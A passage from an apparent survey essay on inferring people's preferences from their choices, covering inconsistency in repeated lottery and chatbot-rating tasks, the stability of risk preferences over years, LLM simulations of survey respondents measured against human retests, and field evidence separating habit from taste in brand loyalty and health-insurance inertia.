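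Researchers disagree about how much of the switching is deliberate. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data can't rule out tastes that change with every question, even when identical questions come in a row. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the leading explanations and attributes most mixing to ordinary random choice, with small contributions from a taste for mixtures and from an inability to compare the options. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (*Beyond Noise*, 2025) ran a similar experiment with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. The rate of inconsistent answers was 34 percent on easy pairs and 38 percent on hard ones when the repetitions were scattered, and 20 and 27 percent when they were consecutive. Manghi and colleagues treat the inconsistency that remains in the consecutive rounds as mostly deliberate. Some of the drop occurred because scattered pairs came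 up four times and consecutive ones only three, which left fewer chances to switch. The gap between easy and hard pairs was also much smaller than in Los Angeles, so the earlier finding that people hardly ever switch on easy questions may depend on which lotteries count as easy.

The tendency to switch seems to last, whatever its cause. In Rome, students who had switched on a pair in the scattered rounds switched on it in the consecutive rounds about 34 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for students who had not. Agranov and Ortoleva's 2022 overview describes an experiment in which people made each choice 20 times, in four kinds of problem. Some people mixed their answers in all four kinds, and others picked the same option all 20 times. A person can follow a steady policy and still answer differently when asked again. An observer then needs many choices to learn the policy, and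 even an observer who knows it perfectly can't be sure of the next choice.

Steady behaviour in a group can hide changes in individual choices. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), 142 people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions. Individuals often changed their answers, but the share of people who preferred each lottery hardly moved, so forecasting the group's choices would not have required individual records.

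The split between easy and hard questions also appears in moral judgement. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports studies in which participants answered up to 600 questions about moral scenarios, some of which were repeated. On the repeated scenarios that the researchers had meant to be uncontroversial, more than 99 percent of answers agreed across participants. On the controversial ones in the larger study, individuals gave their own usual answer between 50 and 100 percent of the time, and only 5 of 52 people never varied on any repeated scenario. Some real decisions are inconsistent too. A clearing house for German university admissions asks applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once, then picks one at random to count. According to the 2022 overview, 14 percent of applicants submit rankings that contradict each other without any strategic reason.

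### Ratings of AI answers

Chatbot developers infer rewards from people on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Most datasets for this purpose contain only one rating per person per answer, so nobody can check whether the person would give the same rating again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated near-identical material twice. In 136 of these pairs (20 percent), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale that runs to 100.

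They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with 20 percent overall unless people who rated many such pairs were much more consistent than those who rated few, or the median leaves out raters who never contradicted themselves. The 20 percent is the safer estimate of how often a repeated rating is inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 of the 136 inconsistencies into four types, using only the cases in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no opinion to report, 14 as preferences the person formed on the spot, and 4 as errors in the rating process, such as not reading the answer. They called the last case a genuine preference that had not settled. One person, for example, gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and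 100 on three occasions.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57 percent of the 44 cases but under 4 percent of the 683 pairs. The 57 percent is not the share of all ratings with no opinion behind them, because the researchers had selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, which excluded settled preferences. The sorting also depended on judgement, since the researchers distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer something.

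The more important result for reward inference from Ghafouri and colleagues is that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were from 0 to 100. For pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 71 percent of repeat ratings fell within 15 points of each other and 17 percent differed by more than 30. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Random errors around a shared opinion would not produce this pattern. Part of it may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

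Consistency doesn't show that a rating is valid either. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person will score the same way each time, but a developer who meant something else by "helpful" will learn the wrong reward from those scores.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want assistants to do with remembered facts about them, deliberately retested some of its participants. Participants chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions, and three days later ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs in total without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. This fits the lottery results, in which people were less consistent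 on close choices, but the sample is tiny. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 57 to 79 percent for the overall figure, and the real uncertainty is wider because the 75 judgements came from only ten people.

People can use a rating scale consistently when they are judging something other than their preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, and their ratings were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but careless use of rating scales probably doesn't fully explain unstable preferences.

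### Risk-taking over the years

Studies that run for years mostly report correlations, which differ from the share of people who repeat an answer. In the town with equal numbers of A regulars and B regulars, 82 percent of commuters take the same route on any two mornings, and the correlation between the two mornings is 0.64. Suppose instead that every commuter is a Boltzmann chooser with the same reward, who takes A, B and C with probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 percent. Then 51 percent take the same route on any two mornings, but the correlation is zero, because knowing a commuter's route on one morning doesn't help predict their route on another. A retest correlation above zero therefore means that a person's record carries information beyond what is true of everybody, which is the claim in the argument from consistency.

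The largest collection of such correlations concerns willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 panel surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. Some measures ask people to describe themselves, as in "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" Others ask how often people do something risky, such as how many alcoholic drinks they had last week. The rest are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

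To compare measures that researchers repeated after different intervals, Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model with three parameters. One way to write it is

correlation after t years = R × [(1 − C) + C × sᵗ].

R is reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not noise, or random error. C is the share of the reliable differences that can drift over time, and s sets how much of that part survives each year. If R is 0.61 and, for illustration, C is 0.5 and s is 0.8, the retest correlation is 0.61 immediately, 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten, and it never falls below about 0.3.

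| Kind of measure | Reliability | Most reliable area | Least reliable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described risk-taking | 0.61 | Recreation, 0.66 | Work, 0.52 |
| Reported frequency | 0.60 | Smoking, 0.91 | Ethical conduct, 0.18 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | Investment, 0.33 | Insurance, 0.21 |

A reliability of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variance between people on a typical task is noise. This is a problem for reward inference, where researchers prefer to learn from what people do rather than from what they say about themselves. The tasks also cover a narrow range of behaviour, since they are brief and nearly always about money. People's reports of how often they do something measure behaviour too, summed over days or weeks of ordinary life, and some of these reports are very stable over time.

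That steadiness needs careful interpretation. Smoking, at 0.91, is the most reliable measure in the collection, so a person's past smoking is excellent evidence about their future smoking. But Bagaïni and colleagues note that frequency measures also reflect opportunity and addiction, and the smoker from the earlier discussion of discounting who wants to stop would produce the same steady record as one who is content to smoke.

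Correlations fell substantially as the interval between measurements grew, though less for the tasks, whose correlations were already low. Self-descriptions and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use were more stable in middle age than among the young or the old. In the same model, major personality traits were somewhat more stable than self-described or reported risk-taking.

The 0.25 comes from the tasks used in large panels, and an observer with a well-designed task can do better. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and remarkable stability over time for two choice tasks. The tasks' estimates matched people's reported financial decisions but were largely unrelated to their decisions in some other areas of life. In *Valuation in major depression is intact and stable in a non-learning environment*, 28 people without a psychiatric diagnosis completed a risk task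 on four visits, and the correlations between visits averaged 0.57. Among 47 people with major depression, the average was 0.54.

The risk measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average and at about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Noise can't explain correlations this low. If a self-description with reliability 0.61 and a task with reliability 0.25 captured exactly the same trait, they would still correlate at about 0.39, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than one percent of the variation in how well measures agreed. So a person may describe herself as a risk-taker every year for decades and choose much the same lotteries each time, yet neither record would help much in predicting the other. An observer who infers her attitude to risk from one kind of record learns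 only about that kind of situation.

Preferences might also change from day to day, which a yearly panel would miss. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) uses a survey run every day in the Netherlands during March and December 2020, in which people divided 10,000 euros between earlier and later payments. On days when national COVID-19 hospital admissions had risen faster, respondents were more averse to risk and more patient. A rise of two standard deviations was associated with a fall in the median yearly discount rate from 2.3 to 0.8 percent.

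Although the survey ran daily, its 2,020 respondents each answered once in March, and only 246 of them answered again in December, so nearly all of the evidence compares different people on different days. When Goossens and Knoef looked only at changes within individuals, the effects were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Simpler questions about risk and patience showed no link with hospital admissions. Bokern, Linde and Riedl (2021) found that preferences were remarkably stable between the period before the pandemic and the pandemic itself, with some shifts among people whose finances the crisis had hit hard. Together these results are weak evidence that what individuals want changes quickly.

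### Traits, situations and averages

Since Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment* in 1968, psychologists have argued about how consistently people behave. Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in different situations and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3. For example, a child's honesty in one setting was a poor predictor of the child's honesty in another. He concluded that broad traits such as honesty predict particular acts badly, and that psychologists should pay much more attention to the situation.

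Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is like a single exam question, and that no one would judge a student on one question. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day's record correlated weakly with another's, but averages over a couple of weeks correlated strongly.

The arithmetic behind his reply is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists had used for test scores since 1910. Suppose each measurement is the sum of a lasting part, which differs between people, and an error that is fresh each time. If the lasting part has variance T and the error has variance E, the reliability of one measurement is r = T / (T + E). Averaging k measurements leaves the lasting part alone and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

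T / (T + E/k) = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

For a behavioural task with r = 0.25, the error variance is three times the lasting variance. With ten comparable measurements, the formula gives a reliability of 2.5 / 3.25, or 0.77. Five measurements would be enough to match the reliability of a self-description, and about thirty would match that of smoking.

If r is the correlation between two single measurements, the average of k past measurements correlates with a single new one at the square root of r times the square root of the average's reliability. This correlation levels off quickly as k grows, so additional past measurements soon add little to a forecast of one new act.

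| Past measurements | Reliability of their average | Correlation with one new measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The table supports both sides of the dispute. Epstein is right that averaging reveals lasting differences between people. But even predictions based on a lifetime of records could not correlate above 0.5 with the next single measurement, because that measurement has its own error. The middle column is the relevant one for reward inference, which tries to estimate something lasting, while a robot that must guess a person's next move is limited by the right-hand column.

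The formula also assumes that the measurements are comparable, that their errors are independent, and that people do not change between measurements. Most behavioural measures already combine many choices, so ten measurements means ten tasks rather than ten lotteries. If somebody misunderstands percentages in the same way every time, the formula counts the misunderstanding as part of the lasting differences between people, and a reliability of 0.77 then covers both taste and misunderstanding. Averaging makes such a systematic deviation look more like a preference.

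Mischel also argued, with Philip Peake in 1982, that averaging over occasions makes people look steadier within one situation but hardly more consistent across situations. Bagaïni and colleagues' risk measures show the same pattern. Each is fairly stable when repeated, at least with enough items, but the different kinds barely relate to each other.

Laidlaw and Dragan support their premise with two studies from the side that found more consistency. David Funder and Randall Colvin (1991) filmed students in several laboratory situations, such as a conversation with a stranger and a debate, and had observers describe the behaviour. The students' average behaviour changed with the situation, but many differences between students persisted, so those who were more talkative than most in one setting tended to be so in another. Ryne Sherman, Christopher Nave and Funder (2010) had students report,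 on several occasions, a situation from their daily lives and what they had done in it. Each student behaved more consistently across situations that were more alike, and personality also predicted how consistent a student was.

This is reasonable but loose support for the claim that people act in similar ways in similar situations. Both studies describe behaviour in broad terms, and broad descriptions tend to be steadier than specific acts. The studies also compare people with one another, so a student can keep the same rank while changing what he does. The Boltzmann policy distribution has to forecast specific actions, and evidence about talkativeness is little help in predicting whether a cook in Overcooked will go left round the counter again.

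### Retest scores as a ceiling on prediction

People may answer the same question differently on different days, and a forecaster can't predict that variation. Researchers who simulate particular people therefore ask them the same questions twice, and compare the simulation's accuracy with how well each person's first answers match their second.

The best possible forecast of a person's choices can be more accurate than her retest score. Suppose a person answers two-option questions and picks her favourite 80 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, the same as in the three-day retest of chatbot preferences. A forecaster who knew her favourites would be right 80 percent of the time, which is better than predicting from her earlier answers. Now suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to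 36 percent of the questions and chooses at random on the rest. Her answers again agree 68 percent of the time, but no forecaster can do better than 68 percent. For two-option questions, 68 percent agreement therefore means that the best possible forecast is between 68 and 80 percent accurate. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8 percent of strong preferences for people whose ratings it had never seen, and the ten returning participants repeated theirs 74 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the limit for strong preferences could be as high as 85 percent, so the model may still have had room to improve.

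A forecast's correlation with the answers can be at most the square root of the retest correlation, as in the last row of the table. If the retest correlation is 0.76, the limit is 0.87.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a retest after about ten days for one of its surveys and after two years for another. Because some people change their opinions in between, the paper treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on how reliable the original answers were. People have more time to change their minds over two years than over ten days, so the two-year retest sets an easier target.

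The practice became well known through *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. In the 2024 version, the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. The researchers have since revised the study with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5.

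| Source of the forecast | Share of answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model trained on other participants' answers, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The simulation's score of 72.8 is 92 percent of the retest score of 79.5, but always giving the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, would reach 75 percent on the same scale. The simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the person's own retest, which is a fairer measure of how much the simulation captures about individuals. Demographic facts cover almost none of that distance. People's long accounts of their own lives were therefore good evidence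 of how they would answer other questions, which favours the view that individuals have lasting opinions.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a larger public dataset built for the same purpose. Its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions over three rounds and, two weeks later, repeated 88 of them, including classic experiments on biased judgement and a set of shopping choices. Average retest accuracy over 17 tasks was 81.7 percent. On numerical questions, the score depends on how close the two answers are. Two random answers on a long scale differ by a third of its length on average and would score 67 percent, so 81.7 is less impressive than it looks. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first simulations built from these data reached 71.7 percent accuracy, or 87.7 percent of the participants' own retest accuracy. The same paper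 points out that such ratios don't show how many real people a simulation could replace.

Park and colleagues' participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The simulation that used demographic facts predicted their choices with an average error of 0.27. The one that used two-hour interviews and survey answers did no better, with an error of 0.29. Participants' own earlier choices predicted their later ones better than either simulation, with an error of 0.21.

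## Field records that separate habit from taste

Retests keep the question and the setting the same, so they can show that people repeat themselves but not why. In ordinary life the setting sometimes changes, as when people move house, a brand goes on sale, or an employer replaces its insurance plans. Taste and habit then predict different behaviour, as they did for the commuter who moved to a new town.

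### Past behaviour against stated intention

Researchers who ask people about their plans can compare forecasts based on past behaviour with forecasts based on intentions. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled 64 studies that used past behaviour to predict intentions or later behaviour. In a typical study, people aged 17 to 25 answered one question about how often they had done something and one about whether they intended to do it, and the researchers checked what they did over the next week or two.

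Ouellette and Wood separated acts that people can do daily or weekly in much the same setting, such as wearing a seat belt or attending class, from acts that come up once or twice a year in varying settings, such as voting or giving blood. Past behaviour correlated with later behaviour at 0.59 for the frequent acts and 0.27 for the rare ones. Intention correlated with later behaviour about equally for both, at 0.52 and 0.55.

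People usually intend to do what they often do, so the two predictors overlap, and a regression is needed to estimate what each one adds. Let p and i be the correlations of past behaviour and intention with later behaviour, and let c be the correlation between past behaviour and intention. The weight on past behaviour is

(p − c · i) / (1 − c²),

and swapping p and i gives the weight on intention. A weight of 0.45 on past behaviour means that, among people with equal intentions, those whose past frequency is one standard deviation higher later do the thing 0.45 standard deviations more often. Ouellette and Wood ran this analysis on the studies that reported enough detail.

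| Kind of act | p | i | c | Weight on past behaviour | Weight on intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, stable setting | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Rare, changing setting | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

If you know what people plan to do, their past seat-belt use still helps a lot in predicting whether they will wear one next week, while their record of giving blood adds little to predicting whether they will donate.

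Habit would produce this pattern, but lasting tastes could produce part of it. A single rating measures intention imprecisely, and a long record of behaviour may reflect what the rating missed, including how much the person enjoys the activity. Past behaviour still predicted later behaviour in 11 of the 13 studies that controlled for intention, and in all four that also controlled for attitudes and social pressure. But those controls are also short ratings, so they are imprecise too.

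Averaging may also explain some of the gap between frequent and rare acts. A seat-belt record covers dozens of trips and a voting record only an election or two, and averages over many occasions are more reliable. Ouellette and Wood doubt this explanation because an unreliable record should correlate poorly with everything. Their fairly thin evidence is that records of rare acts correlated better than records of frequent acts with people's sense of what others expected of them (0.23 against 0.07).

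The regressions used only eight studies of frequent acts and six of rare ones, and results within each group varied more than expected by chance. Frequency and stability were so closely related that Ouellette and Wood combined them, so their analysis can't show which of the two matters. Stated intentions may also reflect past behaviour, since the two correlated at 0.64 when questions about the past came first and at 0.41 when questions about intention came first.

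The paper also describes Ouellette's study of 141 students, who answered questions about watching television and recycling. Three weeks later, researchers telephoned them for what seemed to be an unrelated survey and asked how often they had done each. Ouellette counted a student's setting as stable if the student named at least two things they always did beforehand. In the regressions, only past frequency predicted later behaviour in stable settings, and only intention predicted it in unstable ones. For television, however, the simple correlation between past and later viewing was 0.59 in stable settings and 0.56 in unstable ones, so past viewing alone predicted later viewing about equally well in both. For recycling, the correlation was 0.96 in stable settings and 0.12 in unstable ones, but only nine students recycled in a stable setting.

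### Students who changed university

A better test is to follow the same people as their setting changes. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) asked 115 students about exercising, watching television and reading a newspaper, roughly a month before they transferred to a new university and again four weeks into the semester there. They scored the strength of each habit by multiplying how often the student did the activity by how stable the setting was, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

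Students with strong habits kept them up when the relevant part of the setting stayed the same, and acted on them less when it changed. For example, those who had always exercised in the same kind of place exercised less if the place changed. Changes in setting had no consistent effect on students with weak habits.

In some cases the change also made students follow their intentions more closely. The table shows how much more often students did something, roughly in standard deviations, for each extra point on a nine-point intention scale.

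| Activity, and what changed | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, the setting as the student saw it | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Television, the location | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper, whether roommates read one | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When students with a strong newspaper-reading habit got new roommates who behaved like their old ones, they read about as much whether or not they intended to. When the new roommates behaved differently, students with equally strong habits followed their intentions as closely as students who had never had the habit. Strong habits in an unchanged setting therefore predicted behaviour well but gave almost no evidence of what the students wanted, if their intentions are a fair guide to that.

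A changed setting can also change what is worth doing. A student who still loves exercise may do less of it because the new gym is further away. Wood and colleagues could partly check for this. If new circumstances had worked by changing students' minds, intentions should have shifted most among those with strong habits and changed settings, but they did not. There was also little sign that students who wanted to drop a habit had chosen settings that would help them.

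The evidence has other weaknesses. Another 47 students never came back for the second questionnaire, although their first answers resembled everyone else's. The students reported their own behaviour in the same session as their intentions at the new university, so some may have adjusted one to fit the other. Seven of the 12 regressions showed the expected pattern, one of them only marginally. When the researchers measured habit by frequency alone, the main result held only for newspapers, and only when the change was in whether other people were present. They also studied breakfast, but could not work out which features of the setting prompted it. A forecaster would need to know in advance which change will break a habit, and this study gives only limited help with that.

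### Repeat purchases at the supermarket

Shopping records don't rely on self-reports and usually cover many purchases by the same household. Households tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) investigated why in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*.

Dubé and colleagues found that inertia in households' brand choices remained after they let tastes vary flexibly between households. The order of purchases helps to separate inertia from lasting differences in taste, because fixed tastes alone would make every order of a household's purchases equally likely. A household's tastes might also drift, so that it prefers one orange juice for a month and then goes off it, but Dubé and colleagues conclude that drift doesn't account for the inertia either. Sales can help to test this. If a discount leads a household to buy a brand it would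 not normally choose, a passing fondness for that brand can't explain why the household buys it again at full price.

They then considered how one purchase could affect the next. Buying a brand may make people like it more, an effect the researchers call loyalty. People may also stay with a brand because looking for others takes effort, or because they haven't learned how good the others are. If learning is the explanation, households should switch more readily as they gain experience. If search effort is the explanation, it should matter less when a shop displays the alternatives prominently. The data fitted loyalty better than search or learning.

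If that is right, habit and taste are not fully distinct, because past purchases have changed what the household values. An observer who infers from repeated purchases that a household prefers the brand is correct about the present. But if a sale had started the household on another brand, it might now prefer that one, and the inferred reward function would not show this. Moving the household to a cheaper brand would also be a real loss to it, at least until its tastes adjusted.

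The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Shopping records begin when a household may already have been loyal to a brand for years, so analysts must assume something about its earlier purchases. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, used simulations and real shopping panels to show that the popular simple assumptions can bias measured inertia by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long. Their method instead estimates the household's starting loyalty along with everything else, assuming that prices and choices had settled into a steady pattern before the records began. This assumption is plausible for mature products such as margarine, but less so for a new kind of product. In their simulations, the method recovered the true values even from short records.

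### Households that moved

People who move to another region provide a test of how long the past affects choices. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, combined data on Americans' grocery purchases and where they had lived. Brands that dominate one part of the country often sell poorly in another. Someone who moves faces the same shops, prices and advertising as their new neighbours but has a different history. If only present conditions mattered, newcomers would immediately buy what their neighbours buy.

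When consumers moved, about 60 percent of the gap between buying patterns in their old and new regions closed at once. The rest took more than 20 years to halve. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that preferences formed by past experience explain 40 percent of the geographic variation in market shares.

A household's purchases in its old region predicted its choices less well after the move, but were still informative decades later. Wood and colleagues' students, by contrast, lost some strong habits within weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that shops in the new region usually stock the familiar brand, so the household still encounters whatever prompts the purchase, whereas the students left their old gym behind. The studies also measure different behaviours, and buying one brand instead of another takes much less effort than rebuilding an exercise routine.

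Households choose whether and where to move, so people who move to a region may already resemble its inhabitants, which would make them seem to adapt faster than they do. The slow part of the adjustment does not reflect purchase habits alone, because past experience also includes childhood meals, old advertisements and friends' tastes. The data also cannot show whether a loyal household would be better off with the local brand.

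### Employees choosing health insurance

Inertia is easier to value in money when the options differ mainly in what they cost. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that overhauled its health insurance and made every employee choose a plan that year. The main plans gave access to the same doctors and differed in how they divided medical bills between the employee and the insurer. Prices changed substantially in later years, but employees who did nothing kept the plan they had. Employees who joined in those years had no earlier plan, so they had to choose at the new prices.

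If new and existing employees had the same tastes, they should have chosen the plans in about the same proportions. Instead, existing employees were much more likely to be in plans that had been attractive under the old prices. The price changes had left some of them in a plan that was worse than another one whatever their medical bills turned out to be, and most of these employees stayed. The plan they kept had better cover, but its extra premium was more than that cover could ever save them, and the doctors were the same, so taste is a poor explanation for their staying.

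An example with invented figures shows how an observer could mistake habit for taste. Suppose 80 percent of new employees choose a cheap plan over an expensive one, while existing employees all started on the expensive plan and only 20 percent have switched. Under the Boltzmann formula with β at 0.002 per dollar, an 80/20 split implies a difference in value of ln(80/20)/0.002, or about $690 a year. From the existing employees alone, the observer would conclude that the expensive plan is worth $690 more to them than the cheap one, but the new employees' choices imply that it is worth $690 less. The difference of about $1,390 is inertia, and an assistant that treated it as taste would leave each existing employee $690 a year worse off.

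Handel (2014), in *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, uses the choices of 8,000 employees and reports that people lose more than $2,000 a year by not readjusting their plans. However, the average loss can be much smaller than the estimated inertia, because inertia in choice models of this kind works as a threshold, and people tend to stay unless another plan beats theirs by roughly that amount. If the threshold is well above $400, someone who could save $400 by switching will usually stay, but loses only $400.

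The comparison also assumes that new employees are comparable to existing ones. New employees tend to be younger, and age affects both health and attitudes to risk. Handel partly addressed this by estimating risk preferences and expected health alongside inertia, but the figures still come from one firm and depend on the model.

*Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* studies choices on a health insurance exchange, a marketplace where people buy their own cover and thousands of dollars are at stake. It infers much smaller switching costs than standard methods do, including the ordinary Boltzmann formula and versions that give each person a random taste drawn from an assumed distribution. Heckman's problem arises if that distribution is wrong, because lasting tastes that it leaves out can be mistaken for inertia.

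In contrast, *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* estimates large inertia on California's exchange, equal to 44 percent of the average premium. In its simulations, eliminating inertia would lower average premiums by 13.2 percent and leave people better off by an average of $902 a year. Part of that gain comes from insurers competing harder when customers are willing to leave, so the gain isn't what one person would save by switching while everybody else stayed put.

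In Handel's simulations, reducing inertia helped employees when prices stayed fixed, but it lowered overall welfare once premiums adjusted to who had joined each plan. Healthy employees left the generous plans, which then became more expensive for the people who remained. Handel's 2011 working paper, *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, estimates that this doubled the existing welfare loss from such sorting. An assistant that correctly identifies one employee's inertia can save her money, but a system that advises the whole firm would also have to predict how prices respond.

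### Changing the default

Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, studied a public programme that stopped enrolling people in health insurance automatically. People who did nothing were no longer enrolled, and enrolling took one extra step. Enrolment fell by 33 percent, and the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

Economists have sometimes defended such hurdles by arguing that people who don't bother to apply must value the benefit least, which is reward inference from inaction. Shepard and Wagner argue that this is a poor defence of hurdles in insurance, because the people who value cover least also tend to cost the least to insure. The size of the drop also casts doubt on the inference itself. An observer who looked only at the automatic scheme would have found that nearly everyone in it accepted insurance, while one who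 looked only at the later scheme would have concluded that a large group did not want it. The difference comes from one step in the application process, and it is hard to believe that this step changed how much people valued being insured.

A forecaster can account for inertia without knowing why people keep making the same choices. Rawat and Rust note that models which only summarise behaviour can predict the effects of some policy changes, if similar changes have happened before. To judge whether people gain from a change, however, an analyst has to estimate their preferences, and if the model leaves out inertia, the estimate counts it as part of those preferences. Adding a term for inertia can improve the forecast, but the analyst still has to decide whether the term represents something people value.

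Field records alone often can't show whether people repeat a choice out of habit or taste. An observer might assign people to options at random, for example by giving some shoppers a free month of a different brand, and see whether they stay with it when the month ends. That would show whether past choices cause later ones without the assumptions about movers, new employees or unseen tastes that most of these studies rely on, but it would not show why. An employee may stay in an expensive plan because she has never compared it with the others, or because avoiding an evening of paperwork is worth more to her than the $400 she would save. Her record would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would she be glad if an assistant switched her plan.

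## Studies of behaviour that changes while it is observed

The argument from consistency assumes that people choose by roughly the same rule on Friday as they did on Monday. That assumption failed in some of the field records, where students with strong habits dropped some of them within weeks of changing university. People also learn, tire and change their minds when their surroundings stay the same, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give their older choices.

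### Letting old choices fade

Suppose the commuter has two routes, A and B, and an observer forecasts her choices with the Dirichlet formula, leaving out reward and setting α to 0.2. She takes A on twenty mornings and then B on three. The formula gives B a probability of (3 + 0.2) / (23 + 0.4), or 0.14, on the next morning. The forecast would be the same if the three Bs had been scattered among the As, because the formula treats the choices as exchangeable. If something changed on the twenty-first morning, 0.14 is much too low.

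A simple remedy is to multiply the weight of every earlier choice by 0.7 each time a new one arrives. The three Bs then count for 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19, and the twenty As for a total of 1.14. The chance of B becomes (2.19 + 0.2) / (2.19 + 1.14 + 0.4), or 0.64.

The drawback is a short memory. With a factor of 0.7, the weights cannot add up to more than 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, so an observer who has watched her for ten years forecasts as if they had seen only about three mornings. Suppose that after the twenty As she takes B once, because she was daydreaming at the junction. The forecast for B jumps from 0.05 to 0.32, whereas plain counting would put it at 0.06.

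| Weight kept each morning | Effective memory | Chance of B after 20 As and 1 B | Chance of B after 20 As and 3 Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain counting) | Every morning | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 20 mornings | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 10 mornings | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 mornings | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0 | Last morning only | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A setting that detects change quickly also counts slips as change. The best factor depends on how often people change compared with how often they slip, which can't be worked out from the formula.

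### People who are still learning

The bottom row of the table is good enough for one kind of changing person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who watches someone learn and sees the actions but never the rewards. They assume that the learner has "no regret", which means that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. Regret is the total reward the learner would have collected by taking the best action every time, minus the total actually collected.

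In this example, the commuter's reward is 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. If she takes A on 10 of her first 100 mornings and B on the rest, her total regret is 5, an average of 0.05 a morning. She has no regret in the technical sense if her experiments become rare enough for that average to approach zero.

Each morning the observer has to name the route that is best for her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that naming the route she took the day before is enough:

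1. The observer's answer on Tuesday is her choice on Monday, so the observer loses on Tuesday exactly what she lost on Monday.
2. Added up over time, the observer's losses are therefore her own losses, one day late.
3. On the first morning there is nothing to copy, and a bad guess costs at most 1.
4. The observer's total loss is therefore at most her regret plus 1, and if her average loss shrinks to zero, so does the observer's.

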